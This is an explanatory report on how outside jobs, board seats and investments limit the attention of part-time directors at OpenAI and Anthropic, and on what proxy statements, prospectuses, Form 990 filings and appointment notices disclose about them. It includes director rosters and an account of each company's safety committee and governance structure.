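# Outside commitments of directors at frontier AI developers

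## How outside commitments affect a director's attention, and where they are disclosed

A company's board of directors has final legal authority over it. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and supervises the managers who run the business. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, the board also oversees decisions such as whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most members of these boards are non-employee directors, who do not work for the company and serve part-time. They also run other businesses, sit on other boards, teach, advise governments and invest. Any such post or financial interest is an outside commitment. These commitments limit the attention a director can give to AI risk, and the public learns about them mostly from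 documents that companies write for other purposes.

### How a part-time board works

A part-time board does most of its work in meetings, usually four to eight regular ones a year, with extra calls for urgent matters. Management sends papers a few days ahead. The directors read them, listen to presentations, ask questions and vote. Between meetings, a director might read a monthly update or talk to the chief executive, but otherwise she does her other work.

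Committees of a few directors each do a board's detailed work. An audit committee checks the accounts, a compensation committee sets executives' pay and a nominating committee looks for new directors. AI developers also use committees for safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At Alphabet, the audit and compliance committee does much of the risk oversight.

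Nearly everything these directors know about the company comes from management. Before a model's test results reach the board, staff write them up and executives choose which ones to present. A director with enough time can get around this by talking to the researchers, calling an outside expert or asking for the full results. Nobody schedules that work for her, so it is probably what she drops first when she is short of time.

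The law gives directors a lot of room in how they divide their attention. They owe their company a duty of care, which obliges them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of oversight, which obliges them to watch for trouble between decisions. The main cases on oversight come from Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system or knowingly ignore the one they have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a fatal listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the same court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board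 had no committee, regular agenda item or reporting process for food safety, the central risk to the business.

A court asks whether an oversight system existed and whether the directors used it in good faith. No statute or ruling sets a minimum number of hours. A director who attends meetings, reads the board papers and follows up on the warnings in them has very likely met the duty, however many hours that took.

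A company calls a director independent when it has judged, under stock-exchange rules or its own, that the director has no material tie to it. Someone with a full-time job and four other board seats can meet that standard, so the label doesn't show how much attention a director can give the company.

### Four ways a commitment reduces attention

An executive job elsewhere is the heaviest outside commitment, because it takes up most of the working week and can take up the weekend too. A seat on another company's board takes less time in an ordinary month but carries the same legal duties as the seat at the AI developer. Nonprofit boards, professorships and government posts range from a few afternoons a year to full-time work. An investment may take no time at all, but it creates a conflict of interest.

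Most obviously, outside commitments leave a director less time for the AI developer's board. For example, a director might run a software company and sit on two other boards. On Thursday, the AI developer's management sends her 300 pages for a Monday meeting, 60 of them about safety tests on a new model. She has four free hours and spends them all on an acquisition that needs her vote, so she doesn't read about the safety tests.

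A director's companies can also have crises at the same time, which yearly averages hide. Suppose a director chairs the audit committee of a bank, and in the week when the bank's depositors start to withdraw their money, the AI developer discovers that someone has stolen one of its models. He has time for only one board that week, even though he has plenty for both over the year. The risk grows with the number of seats. If every company is in crisis for four random weeks a year, a director with one other board has about an 8% chance that a given crisis week at the AI developer is also a crisis week elsewhere. With three other boards, the chance is about 21%. Real crises are less random, since a director's other companies often belong to the same industry and a single shock can hit all of them at once.

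Recusal, which means withdrawing from a discussion or vote because of a conflicting interest, takes a director out of a decision however much time she has. For example, a board's only security specialist might also be a partner in an investment fund that owns part of a cloud-computing provider. She would leave the room when the board negotiated a contract with that provider, and so would miss any discussion of whether its data centres are secure enough to hold the developer's most dangerous model.

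The slowest effect of outside commitments is that directors lose familiarity with the subject. For example, a professor of computer science might join a board in January and learn how the company tests whether its models can help make biological weapons. She then takes a government job in an unrelated field. By October the company has replaced both the model and the tests, but her questions, though good, are still about the old ones. This matters more at an AI developer than at a water utility, because what directors have to understand changes within a year.

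### The case for outside posts

Investors and their advisers have long worried about the first two effects. They call the problem overboarding, which means holding more board seats than a person can manage. According to UQ Business School's *How firms can benefit from busy directors*, critics say that overloaded directors are more likely to miss meetings, challenge management less and struggle to find time in a crisis. Companies have responded by limiting their directors' other seats. The share of S&P 500 companies with such limits rose from 27% in 2006 to 74% in 2016, according to *Busy Directors*, a research summary published by the European Corporate Governance Institute.

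Work outside the company can also make a director more effective. A director who has lived through a data breach at another company knows which questions to ask at this one, and a former minister knows whom to call in government. A director with a salary and a reputation elsewhere can more easily oppose the chief executive than one who lives on her board fees and so has a reason to keep the seat. If directors had to give the company their undivided attention, the board would be full-time and would depend on the company for its income, as management does.

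At AI developers, the outside posts where a director learns most about AI risk are the ones closest to AI, such as a job at a chip maker, an AI start-up or a research institute that takes money from the industry. These posts are also the most likely to require the director to recuse themselves.

Economists have tested the trade-off in studies of "busy" directors, usually independent directors with several board seats, and their results conflict. Cashman, Gillan and Jun, in *Going overboard?*, traced the conflict to differences in the companies sampled and in statistical design, and on balance found a negative association between busy boards and firm performance. They also found that the conclusions change dramatically with the use of firm fixed effects, which in effect compare each company with itself over time. *Director attention and firm value* gives better evidence of cause because it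 uses changes in the demands of directors' other seats, which the company under study does not control. It found that distracted directors spend less time monitoring and advising managers. ECGI's summary argues that busy directors need not harm shareholders, and that the outcome depends on whether what a director learns at one company carries over to another and on how directors respond to each other's effort. Tham (2024), in *A global review of the literature on and proxies of busy boards*, found that studies favouring busy directors broadly agree that they spread knowledge between companies, with a stronger effect at younger ones. The usual explanation is that young companies mainly need advice and mature ones mainly need monitoring. Overseeing safety is monitoring, so busy directors may suit OpenAI and Anthropic less well than the companies' youth would suggest. These studies mostly count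 seats on listed companies' boards and measure financial results, so they bear on AI risk only by analogy.

### What companies must disclose

Most public information about directors' commitments is in four kinds of document. A listed US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting. A company files a prospectus on Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Form 990 is the public tax return of a US nonprofit. An appointment notice is a company's announcement of a new director, often in a blog post. The table shows which facts about a director each document must contain.

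| Fact about the director | Proxy statement | Prospectus | Form 990 | Private company's appointment notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main jobs, past five years | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |
| Seats on public companies' boards, past five years | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |
| Seats on private or nonprofit boards | Optional | Optional | No | Optional |
| Number of board meetings | Yes | Optional | No | Optional |
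| Attendance below 75% | Yes | Optional | No | Optional |
| Average weekly hours | Optional | Optional | Yes, as an estimate | Optional |
| Company's deals in which the director has an interest | Above $120,000, with exceptions | Above $120,000, with exceptions | Some | Optional |

The rules for the proxy statement and the prospectus come from Regulation S-K, which lists what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to tell investors besides their accounts. Item 401, which appears in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400 — Management and Certain Security Holders*, requires a company to give each director's principal occupations over the past five years and every directorship held in that period at a company with SEC reporting duties. A private company must therefore be named if the director works there, but not if the director only sits on its board. Many companies name private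 boards anyway when these add to a director's credentials, according to *Navigating SEC Disclosures* from the law blog Securities Lawyer 101. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, counts only public boards when it tests whether a director is overboarded (sits on too many boards), and it typically objects above five, so a director who runs a start-up and sits on two public and six private boards would pass.

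*§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a company's proxy statement to give the number of board meetings in the last fiscal year and name each director who attended fewer than 75% of the combined meetings of the board and his or her own committees. The combined figure can hide absences from a single committee. If the board and audit committee each meet eight times and a safety committee meets four times, a director on both committees could miss every safety meeting, attend all the others and go unnamed with 80% attendance. The company must also list the members and meeting counts of its audit, nominating and compensation committees, but not of a safety committee, although it must describe in general terms how the board oversees risk. The law firm Cooley's *SEC issues new set of interps regarding new Item 407* reports an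 SEC staff reading that resolutions directors sign without meeting don't count as meetings, so a low count can understate how often a board acted.

eCFR's *§ 229.404 (Item 404) Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* covers deals between the company and its directors. The company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or close relative has a material interest, including the amounts, and must set out its policy for approving such deals. An interest doesn't count if it arises only from a seat on the other company's board, from a stake of under 10% in that company, or from both together. If a director sits on a cloud provider's board and their family owns 9% of it, the rule doesn't require disclosure when the AI developer signs a contract with the provider, even one worth billions. The relationship may still be disclosed under Item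 407, which requires the company to describe, by category, the relationships its board considered before it called a director independent. The $120,000 threshold may also rise. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) reported that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda had floated a higher one, or a looser test of materiality in its place.

A prospectus covers two more fiscal years of related-party deals than a proxy statement does. The SEC's *Form S-1*, in its 2016 edition, requires directors' biographies, related-party deals and independence judgments, but not meeting counts or attendance. Investors in a newly listed company generally have to wait for its first proxy statement to learn about directors' attendance.

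Form 990 is the only one of these documents that must include directors' hours. The instructions from the IRS, the US tax agency, require the nonprofit to estimate hours for everyone who was a voting board member at any time in the tax year, and the form has a separate line for hours at related organisations. Nonprofit Issues' *Must a volunteer director report hours worked?* explains that unpaid directors count too and that an answer such as "as needed" is incorrect. The figure is the organisation's own estimate, averaged over a year, and with extensions the return can arrive more than ten months after the year ends. The OpenAI Foundation files Form 990, but Anthropic and Alphabet do not because they are companies.

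A listed company must generally file a notice with the SEC within four business days when a director leaves its board or joins it without a shareholder vote, according to *Common 8-K Triggering Events* (2025), a checklist from the law firm Weil. Private companies have no such duty. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced directors in posts on their own websites, where each company decides when to publish and which of the director's other positions to mention. If a post leaves out a board seat, a reader can't tell whether the director gave it up, never held it, or still holds it.

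Some facts fall outside all of these rules. A director's seats on the boards of private companies become public only if the company chooses to name them or another rule happens to cover them. No filing breaks down directors' hours by topic, so even a Form 990 figure combines time spent on safety tests with time spent on grants or a corporate restructuring. Private investments are the largest gap. Companies must report directors' holdings of the company's shares, and the rule on deals covers some interests in suppliers and customers, but no rule requires disclosure of a stake in a rival that never does business with the company.

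## OpenAI: what appointment notices and biographies show

OpenAI has eleven directors, ten of whom don't work for the company. Because OpenAI is private, most public information about the directors' other posts comes from its website, its appointment notices, and journalists' lists of who runs the company.

### Two boards with almost the same members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it announced a recapitalization that changed the ownership and share structure of the business. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, the Foundation held 26% of Group when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft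 held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation can choose Group's whole board, despite holding only 26% of the company, because it owns a special class of stock with the sole right to appoint directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that this power is not exclusive.

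The Foundation has used its right of appointment to fill Group's board with nine of its own eleven directors. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend Group's board as observers, who can speak but not vote. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to "avoid fragmented governance".

When the Foundation's board supervises Group's board, nine people are mostly supervising themselves. They oversee both Group, a fast-growing business, and the Foundation, a charity that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) ranked among the best-endowed philanthropic organisations in the world. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that the Foundation still had no chief executive, so directors probably do some of the work of setting up its grant programmes. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent of the business and got no answer.

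### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California each agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization in return for commitments. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and the California attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments made to Delaware, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025).

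Both lists protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which remains a committee of the Foundation's board and governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before it releases a model, or stop the release altogether, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policies. For example, it could hold back a model whose ability to write malicious code tested just below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards.

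The California Attorney General's memorandum also obliges the Foundation and Group to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security. When SSC members or Group directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter has testified in court that the SSC formally requested delays to two models.

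The scope of the approval right is less clear. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. A model release clearly qualifies. A plan to let an unreleased model work unattended on the company's own servers might also qualify, because the committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, but outsiders can't check. A broader right would require the committee's part-time members to understand more decisions.

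The attorneys general also set conditions for the SSC's chair and named Kolter as the first. The chair must be a Foundation director and may not sit on Group's board. He may still attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives everything Group's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security.

Within a year of the recapitalization, one more director besides the chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's wording requires at least two directors, including the chair, who are not on Group's board, and Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording is less clear, because it requires that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit) will serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" refers to the deadline, but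 not if it refers to October 2025, in which case one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on Group's board. In June 2026 OpenAI still described on its website a Foundation director who would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which fits the stricter reading better. Under that reading, the overlap between the boards would have shrunk by one person, but Christiano's appointment left the same people on both.

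Most of Group's directors must be independent, and Group's board decides who meets the standard. Group must also have three committees made up only of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. If each had three members, Group's eight non-employee directors would have nine committee seats to fill. Some of them also sit on the SSC, and the Foundation has a Mission & Strategy Committee whose members must be available to meet the California attorney general's staff twice a year. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board.

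Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum sets minimum hours, limits directors' other board seats, or bars them from running other companies. An SSC member could comply with every condition while working full-time elsewhere.

Staff could do some of the work that would otherwise take directors' time. The memorandum requires Group to give the Foundation the employees, services and access it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. A few full-time analysts could read test reports, question researchers and tell the SSC which results deserve its attention. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing Group, although it had hired people for its grants and general operations. OpenAI may have assigned some without announcing it.

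### The current roster

OpenAI's website listed eight directors in June 2026. The Information, a technology news site, gave each director's main current or former job in an organisation chart updated on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment.

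Older board lists help establish dates and departures. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) covered the board that took over after the previous one dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) listed seven members in March 2024. Two, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, had left by June 2026. Simo left to become an OpenAI executive in 2025, and Summers resigned that November, a few weeks after the recapitalization.

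In the table, a dash means the sources in the last column list no such post. "Both" means seats on the boards of the Foundation and of Group.

| Director | Main job | Other boards | Other posts | Seat and committee at OpenAI | Joined | Source for jobs and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder and chief executive, Sierra (AI start-up) | – | – | Both (chair) | Nov 2023 | The Information |
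| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | – | – | Both | Returned Mar 2024 | The Information |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive, Quora | – | – | Both; SSC | 2018 | The Information |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive, Gates Foundation | Pfizer, as of 2024 | – | Both | Mar 2024 | The Information |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel, Sony | – | – | Both; SSC (2024 line-up) | Mar 2024 | The Information |
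| Paul Nakasone | Former director, US National Security Agency | – | – | Both; SSC (2024 line-up) | Jun 2024 | The Information |
| Zico Kolter | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | – | – | Foundation; SSC chair; observer at Group | Aug 2024 | The Information |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive, Global Infrastructure Partners | – | Senior managing director, BlackRock | Both | Jan 2025 | The Information |
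| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive, Nubank | – | – | Both | Jul 2026 | Dina |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive, BNY | BNY (chair) | – | Both | Jul 2026 | Dina |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Foundation; SSC; observer at Group | Sep 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |

Desmond-Hellmann was on Pfizer's board according to a mid-2024 list in the Observer, but she may have left since. Pfizer is a listed company, so its latest proxy statement would show whether she is still a director. Readers can check any seat at a listed company this way if they already suspect which company it is.

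The dashes are weak evidence that a director has no other posts. When Seligman joined in March 2024, she was on the boards of three listed companies: the media group Paramount Global, the gene-therapy firm MeiraGTx and the space company Intuitive Machines. That list is out of date because Paramount has since merged with another company, but it shows how much a roster can omit when it gives only one job per person.

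### How many directors run another company

Before July 2026, three of OpenAI's seven non-employee directors ran another company. D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website that also offers access to AI chatbots. Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by the asset manager BlackRock. Taylor runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. The Information's chart lists him only as Sierra's co-founder, so a reader relying on it would probably count two.

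Vélez and Vince raised the number to five of nine. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with customers across Latin America. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, a bank whose main business is holding and keeping track of securities for investors. When Christiano joined in September, the proportion became five of ten.

The change was larger on Group's board, because Kolter and Christiano don't have seats there. Three of its six non-employee directors ran other companies before July, and five of eight did afterwards. Including Altman, six of the nine people who vote on Group's business are chief executives.

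Two of the five are bankers and a third works for an asset manager, so their busiest weeks could coincide. A run on the financial markets would occupy Vélez, Vince and Ogunlesi at once. If OpenAI discovered a serious security breach in the same week, three of Group's eight non-employee directors would have urgent work elsewhere.

The appointments also bring experience that the board lacked. Large banks face constant cyberattacks, and their chief executives have to satisfy regulators who can inspect the banks at any time. Someone who has run one should know how to ask whether a control works in practice. Five chief executives who ask good questions may oversee a company better than five retired directors who don't, but only if they read the board papers.

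ISS's overboarding test counts only seats at listed companies, so a director's two OpenAI seats currently add nothing to the total. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, the two seats would together add one.

### The members of the Safety and Security Committee

The SSC's predecessor, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, included Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with D'Angelo and Seligman, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a committee of non-employee directors, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Christiano's appointment brings the committee to five.

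Sources from 2026 confirm three of the five members. The OpenAI Foundation's September notice names Kolter as chair and Christiano as a member, and Inside Philanthropy described D'Angelo as a member in August. Nakasone and Seligman are counted as members because they were in the 2024 line-up and there has been no announcement that they left.

**Zico Kolter** is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who researches machine learning and how to make AI systems robust against attack. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, he headed the university's machine learning department, was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security start-up he co-founded. The 2026 rosters mention neither company post, so they don't show whether he still holds them.

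He could have the largest workload of any non-employee director at OpenAI. He chairs the SSC, sits on the Foundation's board, and has the right to attend every meeting of Group's board and its committees. If he attended them all, he would spend more days in meetings than Group's voting directors. If he didn't, he would still receive the papers, which are useful to a chair who can pick out what matters to safety. His research lets him understand a technical report faster than most directors, and because his field changes in step with the company's models, he is also less likely to lose familiarity with the subject.

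**Paul Christiano's** position is more complicated because he joined the committee while working for the US government. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests the most capable AI models, including for abilities relevant to national security. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. While there, he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

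In a footnote at the end of its notice of Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, "As a Senior Technical Advisor," he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his title at CAISI, so the recusal applies to his government job. The notice does not restrict his work on the SSC, including its discussions of model tests.

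The recusal is on the government side because federal conflict-of-interest law bars government employees from taking part in official matters that affect the financial interests of an organisation they serve as a director. The recusal covers evaluations of every company's models, presumably because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI.

CAISI might test an OpenAI model and send the company its findings. If the SSC then had to decide how much weight to give them, Christiano would be judging his other employer's work, a case the notice doesn't address. He may also know things about competitors' models from his time at CAISI that he can't share with the committee.

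The recusal's effect on his time is also uncertain. Evaluating models was part of his work at CAISI, so he may now have less government work, or CAISI may have given him other tasks. The notice doesn't give his hours there or state whether the post is full-time. It describes him as the founder of the Alignment Research Center but doesn't specify whether he still has a role there.

**Adam D'Angelo**, who runs Quora, is the only committee member who runs a company. He is also the longest-serving director and, according to Inside Philanthropy, the only one left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. He therefore knows more than his colleagues about how earlier safety disputes went, and can catch up faster after a busy month at Quora. Before Quora, he was Facebook's chief technology officer.

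**Paul Nakasone**, a retired US Army general, directed the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government systems. He is an expert on attacks by foreign states, a central concern for OpenAI because its models are valuable targets for theft. After leaving government in 2024, he became the founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. The Information's chart lists only his former NSA post.

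**Nicole Seligman** is a lawyer and a former executive vice-president and general counsel of Sony. She no longer has a full-time executive job, but her three other board seats in 2024 could still have filled her schedule. Listed companies' boards also tend to meet in the same few weeks around quarterly results.

On paper, SSC members have more available time than the rest of the board. One of the committee's five members runs another company, compared with four of the five non-employee directors outside it, all except Desmond-Hellmann. The two bank chief executives OpenAI added to its board don't take part in safety decisions on releases, unless either has since joined the SSC.

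This helps less than it might seem, because the full boards also make decisions that affect what reaches the SSC. Group's board supervises the security budget, the pace of product launches, and the executives who decide which test results to send to the committee. Three SSC members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on that board, so they have to find time for the work of both.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

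OpenAI presented the two bankers as people who can help a growing business. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that both had led global institutions through technological and market change with "disciplined governance" and "resilience", and it cited their philanthropic commitments in healthcare, education and the arts. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world. Dina saw another motive, which is that a company expecting to sell shares to the public wants directors whom investors already know. OpenAI was considering a listing as early as 2027.

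OpenAI's reasons for appointing Christiano were about oversight. Taylor said that his experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight and the SSC's work, and the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". In a post quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

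These are all reasons to want the person on the board, but they don't show whether a bank's chief executive or a government adviser has enough time for the job. Companies rarely discuss that when they announce a director. OpenAI cited Vélez's and Vince's leadership of large institutions as their qualification, but those roles also compete for their attention.

### What the notices leave out

An appointment notice describes a director on the day he or she joins. OpenAI has no duty to update it, and the list on its website gives directors' names but not their jobs. A reader who wants to know what Seligman or Kolter does now has to combine notices from 2024, journalists' charts and other organisations' websites, and cannot be sure the result is complete. Departures are harder to follow, because OpenAI removes former directors from the list and does not record there when they left.

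The gaps are larger for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's website calls all seven of the non-employee directors it listed in June independent, but doesn't include the test they passed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish that test and the membership of Group's three independent committees. It also noted that Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers large enough for the company to profile them on its website. These relationships may create a conflict when Group's board discusses prices or products for banks. The notices omit the directors' private investments, including Altman's.

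The notices also do not indicate how much time OpenAI expects from its directors, so readers have to rely on the estimates in the Foundation's Form 990.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so it doesn't publish a proxy statement. It has taken a first step towards a listing. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The SEC's staff can comment on a confidential draft before investors see it. As The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* explained, a company can prepare for a listing this way without releasing its financial statements or risk disclosures, and the directors' biographies in the draft stay private too. OpenAI said that it hadn't decided on timing and that some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed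 confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market* reported.

In October 2026, NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that OpenAI's plans to go public were on hold. Altman had ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety were so prominent. If OpenAI revives the plan, it will have to make its prospectus public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The prospectus would be the first single document to include both its directors' biographies and their larger dealings with OpenAI.

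## Anthropic: what the 2026 prospectus shows

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone public, a step that OpenAI put on hold. It filed a public prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus includes the biographies of all its directors. When it filed, Anthropic had six directors and one empty seat. Two of the six are the chief executive and the president, and the other four serve part-time.

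### Who elects the directors

Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate body chooses most of its directors. That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no Anthropic shares. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had all worked for Anthropic as outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gain the power "over time" to elect a majority of the board.

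The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to the company's profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published after the listing, explained that this majority is four of the seven seats and that the founders effectively control the other three.

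Anthropic's seven co-founders all belong to Founder LLC, which holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, therefore need at least two of the other five founders to agree with them.

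The Trust nominates the director for one of its four seats but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove anyone, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported. The founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei is already a member, according to Reuters. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do the nominating, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. The Trust's share makes Anthropic one. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said that the changes Anthropic made before the listing "watered down" the Trust's authority but didn't fundamentally change the company's governance, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

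At most listed companies, shareholders can vote against a director they think sits on too many boards, and ISS may advise them to. At Anthropic, public shareholders have no vote on the Trust's seats, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, can outvote them on the rest. Only the trustees or the founders could therefore replace a director who neglected the board for another job.

Outside shareholders may gain more influence once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. But the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, Reuters reported, so shareholders might have to wait up to three years to vote out a director who has taken a second full-time job.

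### The current roster

In April 2026 all seven seats on Anthropic's board were full. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, had been a director since 2024. He was on the board when Anthropic added Chris Liddell in February (Anthropic, 2026; Chowdhry, 2026) and when it announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment in April. The Trust's directors (Kreps, Liddell, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings) then outnumbered the other three for the first time, nearly three years after Anthropic created the Trust.

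Kreps has since left, and must have done so between April and early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post that goes through the board seat by seat, showed one of the Trust's four seats vacant on 7 October. Financial Express named six directors, without Kreps, in its coverage of the prospectus later that month.

His departure left the Trust's directors without a majority. With three of them and three others, a vote to delay a model could end in a tie. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold the three seats that the Trust fills alone, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to fill the empty seat and restore their majority.

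Anthropic may have filled the seat since October. Now that it is listed, it would generally have to report a new director to the SEC, so readers can check its filings.

As in OpenAI's table, a dash means that the source lists no such post.

| Director | Main job | Other boards | Other posts | Seat and committee at Anthropic | Joined | Source for jobs and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | – | Member, Founder LLC | Founders control the seat | 2021 | Anthropic |
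| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | – | Member, Founder LLC | Founders control the seat; chair of the board; nominating committee | 2021 | Anthropic |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor, Spark Capital | – | – | Founders control the seat | 2023 | Financial Express (seat only) |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and former chief executive, Netflix | Netflix (chair), as of May 2025 | – | Trust elects; lead independent director | May 2025 | Reuters |
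| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer, Microsoft and General Motors | Commonwealth Fusion Systems; Council on Foreign Relations | – | Trust elects; safety and risk committee | Feb 2026 | Anthropic |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive, Novartis | – | – | Trust elects; safety and risk committee; compensation committee (chair) | Apr 2026 | Financial Express |
| Vacant in October 2026 | | | | Trust elects | | |

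One of Anthropic's four non-employee directors, Narasimhan, runs another company, compared with five of ten at OpenAI. But OpenAI Group has eight non-employee directors, so each of Anthropic's four has more of the board's work to do.

**Yasmin Razavi** probably has a full working week too. She is an investor at Spark Capital, a venture-capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. Partners at such firms usually sit on the boards of several start-ups they have funded. The prospectus could leave out these board seats, so the dashes in her row are weak evidence of how busy she is.

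Before the listing, Anthropic's preferred shareholders, who were mostly its investors, elected Razavi. She now depends on the founders' votes to keep her seat. Anthropic appears to count her as independent. According to Financial Express, the company described most of its directors as independent in its revised prospectus. Two of the six were executives, so a majority required all four of the others to be independent.

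**Reed Hastings** probably has more free time than the others. He stepped down as Netflix's chief executive in 2023, although he was still its chairman when he joined Anthropic's board. Companies usually appoint a lead independent director when the chair is an executive, as Daniela Amodei is. Hastings holds that post, which normally involves leading meetings without management present and passing the part-time directors' concerns to the chief executive. This gives him a regular chance to ask what management hasn't shown the board.

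When Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board, he also sat on the boards of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company trying to build fusion power plants, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Anthropic named both seats in its notice, although it didn't have to.

### The safety and risk committee

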